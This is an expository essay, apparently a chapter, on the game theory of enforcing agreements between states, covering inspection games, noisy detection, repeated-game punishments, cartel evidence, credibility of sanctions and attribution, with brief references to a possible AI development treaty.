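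In agreements between states, harsher penalties may increase violations, because penalties such as embargoes also hurt the punisher. If a harsher penalty hurts the punisher so much that catching a violation is worth only 2.5 instead of 5, violations double from 20 to 40 percent.

Rewards for compliance can also backfire if the inspector must pay them. *Encouraging compliance*, a 2014 paper on bonuses and fines in inspection games, notes that standard theory predicts more violations when an authority gives bonuses to people who comply. In the example, if the inspector must pay 1 to every party it finds complying, an inspection that finds nothing wrong costs 2, and violations rise from 20 to 33 percent.

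Other critics changed the game's assumptions. In a published exchange, *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), William Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) replaces the two calculating players with populations of citizens and inspectors who imitate whichever of their peers are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle steadily around Tsebelis's equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually disrupts the cycle until one kind of behaviour dies out, and high penalties make crime more likely to be the one that does.

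That restores some of the deterrent effect, but light penalties also suppress crime in this model, and the risk of crime is greatest at intermediate ones. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, neither the penalty nor the gain from crime affects the outcome, which depends on how common crime was at the start. The model is also a poor match for a treaty between a few governments, which have no large population of peers to imitate.

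### Committing to an inspection rate

Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector being free to cut back when violations fall. He considered police who set their patrols first, but assumed they would reduce those patrols as soon as the public stopped offending. The outcome is very different if the inspector can announce an inspection rate and cannot go back on it. Game theorists call this "inspector leadership", and von Stengel traces it to a 1966 paper by the mathematician Michael Maschler.

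Suppose the inspector commits to checking 30 percent of the time. With F = 6, a violation is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 to the party, so it cheats. With F = 16, the same violation is worth −2, so it complies. The penalty matters again because the inspector no longer responds to a higher penalty by checking less often.

The inspector does best to announce the inspection rate from the original equilibrium, which is 40 percent when F is 6. The party is then indifferent between cheating and complying, but von Stengel shows that it must comply in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector could announce a slightly higher rate and make cheating worse than complying. The violation rate therefore falls from 20 percent to zero with the same amount of inspection.

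This works only if the inspector wants compliance. So far, it has cared only about its costs and its rewards for catches. Suppose it also loses 6 from each violation, caught or not. The original equilibrium stays the same, because checking doesn't change that loss. The inspector loses 1.2 on average in that equilibrium, but only 0.4, the cost of the inspections, if it commits to the 40 percent rate.

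Suppose the reward for a catch is quadrupled to 20. The inspector could announce a rate just under 40 percent, let the party cheat every time, and come out about 1.6 ahead. A reward meant to encourage enforcement has made violations profitable for the inspector. This is one way to reach the conclusion of *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) that stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase violations when the inspector leads. In Tsebelis's version, where nobody can commit, stronger incentives reduce violations.

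Keeping the commitment is harder than announcing it. Once everyone complies, the inspector pays for checks that never find anything, and a finance ministry may well question the expense. Von Stengel describes an inspector who decides when to inspect by using a "roulette wheel", a device whose odds the other side can verify. A treaty could specify the odds. An inspectorate that expects to last for decades also has some reason to keep checking, since slackness now may lead to violations later. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies a related case with one long-lived inspector and a population of short-sighted offenders.

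A fixed number of visits is a weaker commitment than a fixed rate, because the inspected party can tell when the visits have run out. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over three months, and the penalty for a caught violation equals the gain from an uncaught one. In von Stengel's model, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4, and the third with probability 1/2. The party complies until the visit and then cheats if any time is left, so it gets away with a violation half of the time even though the inspector keeps its commitment. Hiding the visits would help. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) analyses "silent" inspections, which the inspected party notices only if the inspector raises a false alarm.

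### Theft and inspection in the laboratory

Two 2009 papers tested Tsebelis's prediction, apparently with the same experiment. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* and Rauhut and Junker's *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* both report on 196 people who played as potential thieves or inspectors.

The participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then gave each a role for 30 rounds, and in every round it formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check on one of them, and earned 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some participants started with the light punishment and others with the heavy one.

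Since k/b was 5/10, theory predicted that the theft rate would be 50 percent under both punishments and that inspections would drop from 83 percent under the lighter one to 20 percent under the heavier one. The table shows the range covering the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Light punishment first | Heavy punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
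| Theft, heavy punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Tsebelis was right that inspectors check less when punishment gets heavier, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft fell by roughly 20 percentage points, though under his theory it should not have fallen.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. They simulated players who learn from experience. When these players made no mistakes, the average rates matched Tsebelis's prediction. When about half of each decision was random noise, the rates looked like those of the human participants. This explanation is plausible but not the only one possible, because, as Rauhut and Junker acknowledge, the results depend on the kind of noise.

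Rauhut found that the participants learned slowly, so they might have come closer to the prediction over several hundred rounds. Parties to a treaty rarely get that many. If they respond to a new penalty before the inspectors adjust, the short-run effect that Tsebelis concedes may be the one that matters. But governments can study their opponents' incentives in advance, which people in a laboratory had little time to do.

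In a later experiment, Rauhut (2015, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*) had 200 people play a similar game but varied the inspectors' payoffs instead. Stronger incentives to inspect led to less theft, as the theory predicts, but also to more inspections, which it does not predict. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'. For someone designing an agreement, this means that penalties and support for inspectors can both reduce cheating.

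### When the evidence is noisy

Inspections in these games always reveal the truth, but arms inspectors often work with measurements that contain errors. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first models to the 1960s, when the question was how to check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests. Those models paid little attention to measurement error. That changed after 1968 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with what they can measure. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of these methods in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

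*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats the inspector's decision as a statistical test. The inspector must decide from a measurement whether a party complied or cheated. With the same instruments, the inspector can reduce false alarms only by missing more violations, and vice versa.

Suppose a plant's records and the inspector's measurement of its plutonium differ by a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. A cheat removes 3 kilograms, and the inspector raises the alarm if the measurement falls short of the records by more than some threshold. For the last column of the table, suppose also that one plant in a hundred is cheating.

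| Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed violation | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 kg | 5% | 9% | 84% |
| 2.33 kg | 1% | 25% | 57% |
| 3.09 kg | 0.1% | 54% | 18% |

With the lowest threshold, the test catches 91 percent of cheats and clears 95 percent of the plants that comply. When 10 of 1,000 plants are cheating, the inspector raises about 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so an accused plant is probably innocent. Raising the threshold to 3.09 kilograms makes most alarms correct but lets more than half of the cheats escape.

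The party can exploit the threshold too. If the inspector sets it at 2.33 kilograms, a plant that removes 3 kilograms at once has a 75 percent chance of setting off the alarm. If it removes 1 kilogram in each of three inspection periods, the chance is only about 9 percent each time, or 25 percent overall, provided the inspector judges each period separately. However, the plant then takes longer to obtain the full 3 kilograms.

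Setting the threshold takes political judgment as well as statistics. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the quickest way to detect a violation depends only on technical facts, such as detection probabilities, but that deterring one also depends on political values. Somebody has to decide how bad a missed violation is compared with a false accusation, which often harms the inspectorate as well as the accused.

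Successful deterrence makes alarms less trustworthy. If only one plant in a thousand cheats, about 98 percent of the alarms at the lowest threshold are false. If deterrence succeeds completely, every alarm is false. Yet the inspector can't ignore alarms, because then cheating would be safe. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend inspector leadership to cases with false alarms, and argue that an inspector who announces its procedures can still, under reasonable assumptions, get the other side to comply.

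Inspectors usually limit false accusations by treating an alarm as a reason to test again, not as proof of cheating. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 plants are cheating, and that the inspector uses the lowest threshold and retests every plant that sets off the alarm. About 8 of the 10 cheats fail both tests, along with only 2 or 3 of the 990 innocent plants, so the share of accusations that are false drops from 84 to 23 percent. This works only if the two tests don't share a source of error, such as a faulty scale. The second test also takes time, and the delay may be long enough for a cheat to finish.

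## What supplies the penalty when there is no court?

With no court, the parties to a treaty have to punish a cheat themselves, and the simplest way is to stop keeping the agreement. In the running example, a caught cheat then goes from a pause worth 2.5 to a race worth 1.0.

It loses more if the pause would otherwise have lasted for years. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. Much of the theory and evidence concerns cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) points out that even firms whose cartels were legal generally couldn't rely on anyone else to enforce the agreement, so they had to police one another, much as states do.

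### Grim trigger and tit for tat

A party that follows the "grim trigger" strategy complies until the other side defects, and then defects forever. A party that plays "tit for tat" complies at first and then copies the other side's last move, so it forgives a cheat that returns to compliance. Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat in two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it was the simplest and most successful strategy in both.

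How much either threat deters a party depends on how much that party cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Gan's payoffs describe a single round, but suppose that each side now receives them every period. Against grim trigger, a cheat gets 3.2 once and 1.0 in every later period, while a party that complies always gets 2.5. Complying is at least as good if

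C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δD/(1 − δ), or **δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − D)**.

In the example, δ must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 0.32.

A party that cheats against tit for tat can make amends by complying in the next period while the other side retaliates. It gets 3.2 in the first period, 0.6 in the second and 2.5 in each period after that. Compared with complying throughout, it gains 0.7 in the first period and loses 1.9 in the second, so it is better off complying only if δ is above 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37.

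But a party may not want to carry out tit for tat's threat. If both sides use the strategy and one defects once, they then take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. The victim can prevent this by not retaliating against the first defection. It then gets 2.5 in each of the next two periods instead of 3.2 followed by 0.6, which is better whenever δ is above 0.37. So any party patient enough to be deterred by tit for tat is also patient enough to prefer forgiving.

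Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, because once each side expects the other to defect, defecting yields 1.0 and complying yields 0.6. The threatened penalty is therefore credible, meaning the punisher would still choose to impose it after the violation, at least if the two sides don't talk in the meantime.

### The folk theorem

James Friedman proved in 1971 that, in a wide range of games, grim trigger can sustain any outcome that is better for all the players than an equilibrium of the single game, provided they are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a broader result. Two sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it. With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition, which makes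 it possible to reward players for carrying out punishments. Such results are called folk theorems because, according to Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005) in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, nobody has claimed credit for the original.

Fudenberg and Maskin's extension makes little difference to the running example. A party can always get at least 1.0 by defecting, so the other side can't inflict anything worse than the race.

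The folk theorem shows only that compliance can last. Modica (2025), in *notes for repeated games*, proves that playing the single game's equilibrium in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the other side will defect whatever a party does today, that party has no reason to comply. So even two very patient rivals can race forever, each responding sensibly to the other.

Lopsided agreements can also last. Suppose one side always complies, while the other may defect every third period. The first averages about 1.87 and the second about 2.73. Both do better than they would in a race, so the threat of a race can hold them to this arrangement if they are patient enough. Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of possible outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when players care enough about the future.

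The rivals therefore need some way to settle on one outcome. Overgaard and Møllgaard distinguish two kinds of communication that help. Before an agreement, firms need to tell each other what they intend to do. Afterwards, they need information about what the others have done. With a treaty, negotiators communicate each side's intentions and inspectors report on what each side has done.

The threat of later punishment can fail when both sides know which period is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that period, so both sides defect. Good behaviour in the second-to-last period then earns nothing, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that people often cooperate anyway when the end is far off. One explanation is that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other would retaliate even against its own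 interest. A treaty's expiry date is also less of a problem than a final period, because the parties usually have to deal with each other afterwards.

### Slow detection

Grim trigger deters less if the cheat has time to enjoy its gains before anyone notices. Suppose that the other side finds out after k periods. The cheat gets T in each of those periods and D from then on, so complying is at least as good if

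C ≥ T − δᵏ × (T − D), or **δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − D)**.

| Periods until discovery (k) | Smallest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

This is the deterrence condition again, with δᵏ in place of the chance of detection. A race that is certain to start after k periods deters as much as one that starts at once with probability δᵏ. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that firms face the same difficulty when large orders are rare, because the next chance to retaliate is far away.

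How demanding a δ of 0.91 is depends on the length of a period. If a period is a month, a government with that δ values a payoff a year away at only 32 percent of the same payoff today. Most governments are probably more patient than that.

However, δ also depends on the chance that the relationship ends. A government that gives next month's payoff a weight of 0.99, but sees a 10 percent chance each month that the other side will no longer be able to cooperate or retaliate, has an effective δ of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. A year's delay is then too long to deter cheating. The extreme case is a contest that one side can win permanently. If the rival discovers the cheating only after the contest is over, it has no future cooperation to withhold.

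### Uncertain detection

Now suppose that the other side notices a violation immediately or not at all, and that it notices with probability p in each period. A party that cheats once gains T − C. If caught, it loses C − D in every later period, which is worth δ(C − D)/(1 − δ) today. Complying is at least as good if

**p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C)/[δ(C − D)]**.

When δ is 0.9, the loss if caught is 0.9 × 1.5/0.1 = 13.5 and the gain is 0.7, so a detection chance of about 5 percent per period is enough to deter defection. When δ is 0.5, the loss is 1.5 and the chance has to be 47 percent.

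The single-round version of the game required 32 percent. The repeated game requires much less at a δ of 0.9 because a party that cheats risks many periods of cooperation for one period's gain. The low figure wouldn't apply if one violation could bring in all the gains at once. A party that cheats in every period despite a 5 percent chance of detection would go 20 periods on average before being caught.

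### Punishing when nobody has cheated

In these calculations, the parties never mistake an innocent rival for a cheat, but cartels often can't be sure whether a rival has cheated. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) considered firms that have agreed on a price but can't see what the others actually charge. If a rival offers secret discounts, a firm notices only that it is losing customers, and it would lose some even if no one cheated.

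*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm's problem to that of a dice player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20. With a fair die, the player would lose 20 or more of 50 rounds about 8 percent of the time, 40 or more of 100 about 2 percent of the time, and 400 or more of 1,000 practically never. More rounds provide better evidence of cheating, but they also give a cheat more time to profit.

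Stigler calculated how much extra business a cheat could take before its rivals became suspicious. In a market with two sellers, where 80 percent of customers normally stay with their supplier, a cheat could take an extra 12.6 percent with 20 buyers but only 5.7 percent with 100, because cheating is easier to detect when there are more purchases to observe. He thought that a cartel with weak enforcement would have to keep its price only slightly above the competitive level, so that members would gain little by undercutting it. An arms treaty could likewise set a looser limit when inspections are poor.

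*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed that price wars could hold a cartel together, whereas Stigler had regarded them as a sign that it was falling apart. In the paper's model, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time before cooperating again. A firm that overproduces makes more money now but also makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the wars are set correctly, the expected loss from price wars outweighs the gain from overproducing.

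In this equilibrium, nobody ever cheats. The firms know that a low price must be due to weak demand, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't, a low price would have no consequences, and each firm would start overproducing.

The same idea applies to the running example. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose a false alarm has a 5 percent chance of occurring in each period when both sides comply. An alarm doesn't reveal who cheated, so both sides race for a set number of periods and then return to the pause. The table gives the shortest race that deters cheating and each side's average payoff when both comply, with later periods weighted by δ.

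| Chance of an alarm if one side cheats | Shortest race that deters | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 periods | 2.38 |
| 20% | 5 periods | 2.27 |
| 10% | No race is long enough | 1.00 |

Without false alarms, a 5 percent chance of detection was enough to sustain the pause. With them, the chance that cheating sets off an alarm has to be at least 12.5 percent, even if the sides are willing to race forever, because a party's only reason to comply is the difference between the alarm rates with and without cheating. Racing forever after an alarm would also reduce the average payoff to 2.03, since a false alarm would end the pause after 20 periods on average. Grim trigger doesn't reduce payoffs when the evidence is perfect, but it is a bad rule when mistakes happen.

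### Short, severe punishments

A cartel can punish cheating more harshly than by returning to ordinary competition. The economist Dilip Abreu looked for the most severe punishment that firms would actually carry out, since that determines how much they can collude. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) explains, with extracts from his paper, that the most severe one that treats all firms alike has two phases. In the "stick" phase, the firms do something worse for all of them than ordinary competition, such as flooding the market. In the "carrot" phase, they return to the most profitable cooperation that the threat can sustain.

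The prospect of renewed cooperation gives both sides a reason to carry out the punishment. Suppose the two sides in the running example could impose sanctions on each other that left both with nothing for one period. A side that refused to take part might gain 1.0, but under Abreu's scheme the punishment would then start again, and that side would get nothing in the next period instead of 2.5. With a δ of 0.9, the present value of that loss is 2.25, which exceeds the gain from refusing. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, shows that restarting the punishment in this way works quite generally.

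Abreu also concludes that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime", because one sufficiently bad punishment for each player can deter every violation by that player. This is compatible with Stigler's argument for punishing lesser offences less, because in Abreu's model everyone understands the rules and nobody violates them, so there are no small violations to keep from growing. Real governments misjudge things and sometimes go slightly over a limit, so Stigler's argument still applies to them.

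When evidence is noisy, the parties also have to choose between reacting mildly to weak signs of cheating and reacting severely to strong ones. Abreu studied this problem with David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, and *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation of the result. Reacting mildly to a wider range of signs is generally less efficient, because the additional signs are worse at separating good behaviour from bad. It is better to ignore weak evidence and respond severely to evidence that would be very unlikely if everyone had complied. This works only if the parties would in fact respond severely, which they may find hard when they strongly suspect a false alarm.

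### What happened to real cartels

Porter tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel, using weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained prices, in favour of one in which the railroads also switched between cooperating and competing. Green and Porter report that his estimates imply roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks.

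The estimates fit their model, but switching between cooperation and price wars does not prove that the price wars deterred anyone. Ellison (1994) re-examined the same cartel in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* and found some support for Green and Porter's explanation. Other work has linked the unstable periods to unusually cheap shipping on the Great Lakes and canals, which competed with the railroads. In their survey, Levenstein and Suslow count three separate railroad cartels in the Midwest from 1879 on, which lasted 1.7 years on average. The three failed cartels that a historian sees may be the same events that an economist interprets as one cartel with occasional punishments.

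Across many industries, Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels last about five years on average, though many break up within a year and others survive for decades. The diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown. These samples aren't random, since prosecutors chose some of the cases and historians chose others, and undiscovered cartels may have been different. Still, the long-lived cartels show that rivals can sometimes maintain an agreement without a court.

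Cheating breaks up some cartels, but fewer than Stigler's theory would suggest. More often, cartels end because new firms enter the market or the members can't agree on how to adapt to changed conditions. Penalties for cheating don't solve these problems, or the similar ones a treaty faces when some countries never sign it or technology makes its limits obsolete.

Having many members also makes cooperation harder. Levenstein and Suslow describe a simple model in which a firm that cheats takes the whole market for one period, after which no firm makes a profit. Two firms need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating, and ten firms need 0.9, because each of the ten has a smaller share of the profits to lose. Some cartels have nevertheless succeeded in industries with many firms, almost always with the help of an industry association.

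Members of successful cartels also prefer watching each other to fighting price wars. They set up joint sales agencies or regularly report their sales to one another or to a third party. In a sample of international cartels from the 1990s, 79 percent exchanged sales information to check for cheating, and a third had agreed on payments between members. This fits Green and Porter's model, in which better information reduces the number of price wars that firms fight by mistake.

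*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of how long cartels last, found that those that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to collapse without any action by the authorities. It concludes that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to break up.

That finding counts against relying on frequent price wars to maintain an agreement. It also suggests that false alarms may do more damage in practice than in Green and Porter's model, where firms resume cooperation once the price war is over. Real firms may have stopped trusting each other by then. But the finding does not mean that punishment is useless. A threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, so researchers observe punishments in cartels where deterrence was already failing or the evidence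 was poor.

### Agreeing to forget the violation

When one side has cheated and the other has responded by racing, both get 1.0 when they could be getting 2.5. Either could propose that they forget the violation and start again, and the other would gain by accepting. But a would-be cheat that expects this has much less to fear. Under grim trigger, it would gain 0.7 by cheating, apologise, and go back to 2.5.

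*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that a threat is implausible if punishing one player also hurts the others, because the players may agree not to carry it out. It shows that this limits how much cooperation is possible in many games. The problem is worse for Abreu's stick-and-carrot punishments, since everyone would rather skip the punishment and return to cooperating, and for Green and Porter's price wars, since the firms know that nobody did anything wrong. Economists have not settled how to model such bargaining, a problem that *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls "a longstanding challenge".

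One solution is a punishment that the victim would not want to cancel. In the running example, the cheat could return to compliance while the victim defects for one period. The cheat gets 0.6 and the victim gets 3.2, which is more than it would get by forgiving. Both then return to 2.5. This deters cheating if δ is at least 0.37. A cheat with that much patience would also accept the punishment if refusing meant facing it again the next period. In an AI agreement, this might mean that the country that cheated stops work until the other has caught up.

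This is the same sequence of payoffs that a repentant cheat receives under tit for tat, but here the two sides have agreed in advance that the victim's defection is a penalty and not a new offence, so it doesn't set off another round of retaliation. For that to work, they have to know which of them cheated. If they only have an alarm that could have been caused by either side, or by neither, they can't decide which side to penalise.

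## Will the other parties carry out the penalty?

The other parties may do nothing even when they know exactly who cheated. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He returned to the point in a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?" The debate at the time was mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé wanted to know what would happen next, because a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction," a line quoted by Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

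Iklé was not optimistic. He expected economic and political sanctions to impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones. The injured country might have other plans that it didn't want to disrupt by protesting a violation that had already happened. World opinion would not help for long, because people would forget the violation.

Iklé also distinguished military measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that go further. If the injured countries only restore that situation, he thought, the violator can say "heads you lose, tails we're even." That is too pessimistic for the running example, where going back to the race leaves a caught cheat 1.5 worse off than the pause would have. But a government that values the pause no more than the race loses nothing if the pause collapses. For that government C equals D, so L equals g,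 and only certain detection would deter it. Iklé concluded that the injured countries must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race.

### Punishing must beat tolerating

A penalty is credible only if the punisher would still choose to impose it after the violation. The threat to go back to racing passes this test in the running example, but a harsher penalty may not. Suppose the treaty also calls for a trade embargo. Once racing resumes, the embargo would lower the cheat's payoff by another 1.0 and the punisher's from 1.0 to 0.5. The punisher will impose it only if it expects to gain at least 0.5 in return, perhaps because the cheat will back down or other countries will be deterred from cheating. However firmly the treaty is worded, a country considering cheating can ignore the embargo if it doubts that the punisher expects such a gain.

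Doubt about the response weakens deterrence as much as poor detection does. If q is the chance that the other side responds to a violation it has found in time, and a cheat who meets no response keeps the gain, the deterrence condition becomes p × q × L ≥ g. In the example, if a response is certain, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of detection. If the chance of a response is 50 percent, inspectors have to catch 64 percent of violations. If the chance of a response is below 32 percent, even catching every violation is not enough to deter cheating.

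When several parties could punish a cheat, each would rather leave it to the others. Suppose that ten countries trade with the cheat, and that each country that joins an embargo loses 1 but gives each of the ten a benefit of 0.3. If all of them join, each comes out 2 ahead. But any one of them does better by staying out, because by joining it loses 1 and gains only 0.3. The punishers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. A country that stays out may even gain the trade that the others give up.

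In theory, the parties can make each other carry out penalties by also punishing anyone who fails to do so, but many may not care enough to try. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. Neither group felt threatened. Punishing a violator is therefore left to a few countries with a strong interest in the case, and they may not be powerful enough to do it alone.

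Governments that are reluctant to impose a penalty can use disputed evidence as an excuse. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to convince many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this episode damaged American credibility in later cases. He adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to punitive measures. Better evidence would remove that excuse, but the measures would still be expensive.

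A strong violator can also threaten to hit back. The punisher then stands to lose more by carrying out the penalty, possibly more than it could hope to gain.

### When the culprit is uncertain

Sometimes the punisher is willing but doesn't know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In 1998, someone broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. A strike team sent to Abu Dhabi found only a room full of servers. The culprits were three teenagers, two in San Francisco and one in Israel.

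In the model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal that may miss an attack, point to the wrong suspect or be a false alarm. Retaliation lowers its target's payoff by 1. The defender gets y from retaliating against the culprit and y − 1 from retaliating against someone innocent. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile if the defender's confidence in a suspect's guilt is at least 1 − y. When y is 0.3, the defender has to be at least 70 percent sure.

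The attackers don't know y. Suppose it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The chance of retaliation against a suspect then equals the defender's confidence that the suspect is guilty. If a signal shows only that one of two equally likely suspects attacked, each faces a 50 percent chance of retaliation. If the first suspect starts attacking three times as often as the second, the defender will be 75 percent confident that the first is guilty and 25 percent confident that the second is. The second suspect's risk of retaliation has halved, so it has more reason to attack.

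In this model, better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender who needs to be 70 percent sure receives a signal that points to one country with 80 percent confidence and leaves a 20 percent chance that another country attacked. The defender retaliates every time. Better forensics then divide these cases into some with 95 percent confidence and others with 60 percent. The defender now retaliates only in the stronger cases, so a guilty country that always suffered retaliation escapes it about a third of the time. Reducing false alarms always helps, but detecting more attacks can do harm if the newly detected ones are especially hard to attribute, because they make the defender less sure about everyone.

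Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker attacks less often if the defender can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. But the defender should not promise to retaliate more after every signal, because as attacks become rarer, a larger share of weak signals are mistakes. The paper also advises directing extra retaliation at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. The model has only one defender, so it doesn't cover how several punishers would bargain over whose evidence to believe.

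### Do states keep treaties because they fear punishment?

States mostly keep their treaties, even though penalties are hard to carry out. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that punishment has little to do with this. They attributed most violations to ambiguous treaties, changing circumstances and some governments' lack of money or staff to do what they promised, rather than to deliberate choice. Their remedy was to settle disputes, help governments comply and make everyone's conduct easier to see. Political scientists call this the managerial school.

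Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make few mistakes even though rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and who concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those that would need enforcement.

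Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each set a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs the threat of a two-period trade war. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened trade war has to be longer. Even the threat of a permanent trade war can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

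Many arms treaties have been shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at the number already built or under construction. SALT II required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties made deeper cuts without much enforcement. START, the strategic arms reduction treaty, cut warheads by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the end of the Cold War had changed what both sides wanted.

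Trade supplies their best evidence. As trade rules became more demanding, governments strengthened the penalties. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the accused country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When the World Trade Organization replaced that system in 1995, rulings took effect unless every member voted to reject them. (In 2019 the United States left the organisation's appeals body unable to hear cases by blocking new judges, so an automatic penalty isn't necessarily a permanent one.)

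Some violations are hard to blame on confusion or poverty. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit too. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

Chayes and Chayes, of the managerial school, reasonably answer that a high chance of discovery can deter even a deliberate cheat without sanctions, because it lowers the expected benefit of cheating. In the terms used here, exposure reduces g if the other parties can then protect themselves. Punishment can also do more harm than a minor breach, by starting "a long echo of alternating retaliations," a phrase they borrow from Axelrod. Ronald Mitchell, also of the managerial school, notes that retaliating by breaking the treaty often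 hurts countries that kept it. Answering illegal pollution with more pollution is an obvious case.

Neither side can settle the matter by counting violations. Downs and colleagues concede that strongly enforced treaties are too rare for a proper comparison. Governments may also sign shallow treaties because they want little change, even where enforcement would be easy. Their argument does show that a good record on easy promises is weak evidence about hard ones, such as an agreement to stop developing the most capable AI.

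### The Montreal Protocol

Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties. Most of the early cuts in the chemicals it controls came before ratification, and they cite economists who thought the treaty mainly formalized what polluters were already willing to do. But they were writing in the mid-1990s, before the treaty's limits applied to developing countries.

The protocol also penalizes countries that stay out by barring its members from trading in the controlled chemicals with them. This threat is unusually credible, because the members' own chemical companies profit when a ban shuts out foreign competitors. Practically every country has now joined, leaving almost nobody to use the ban on. The threat may have caused this, but countries may also have joined because substitutes became cheap, or because the treaty's fund helped poorer members pay for them.

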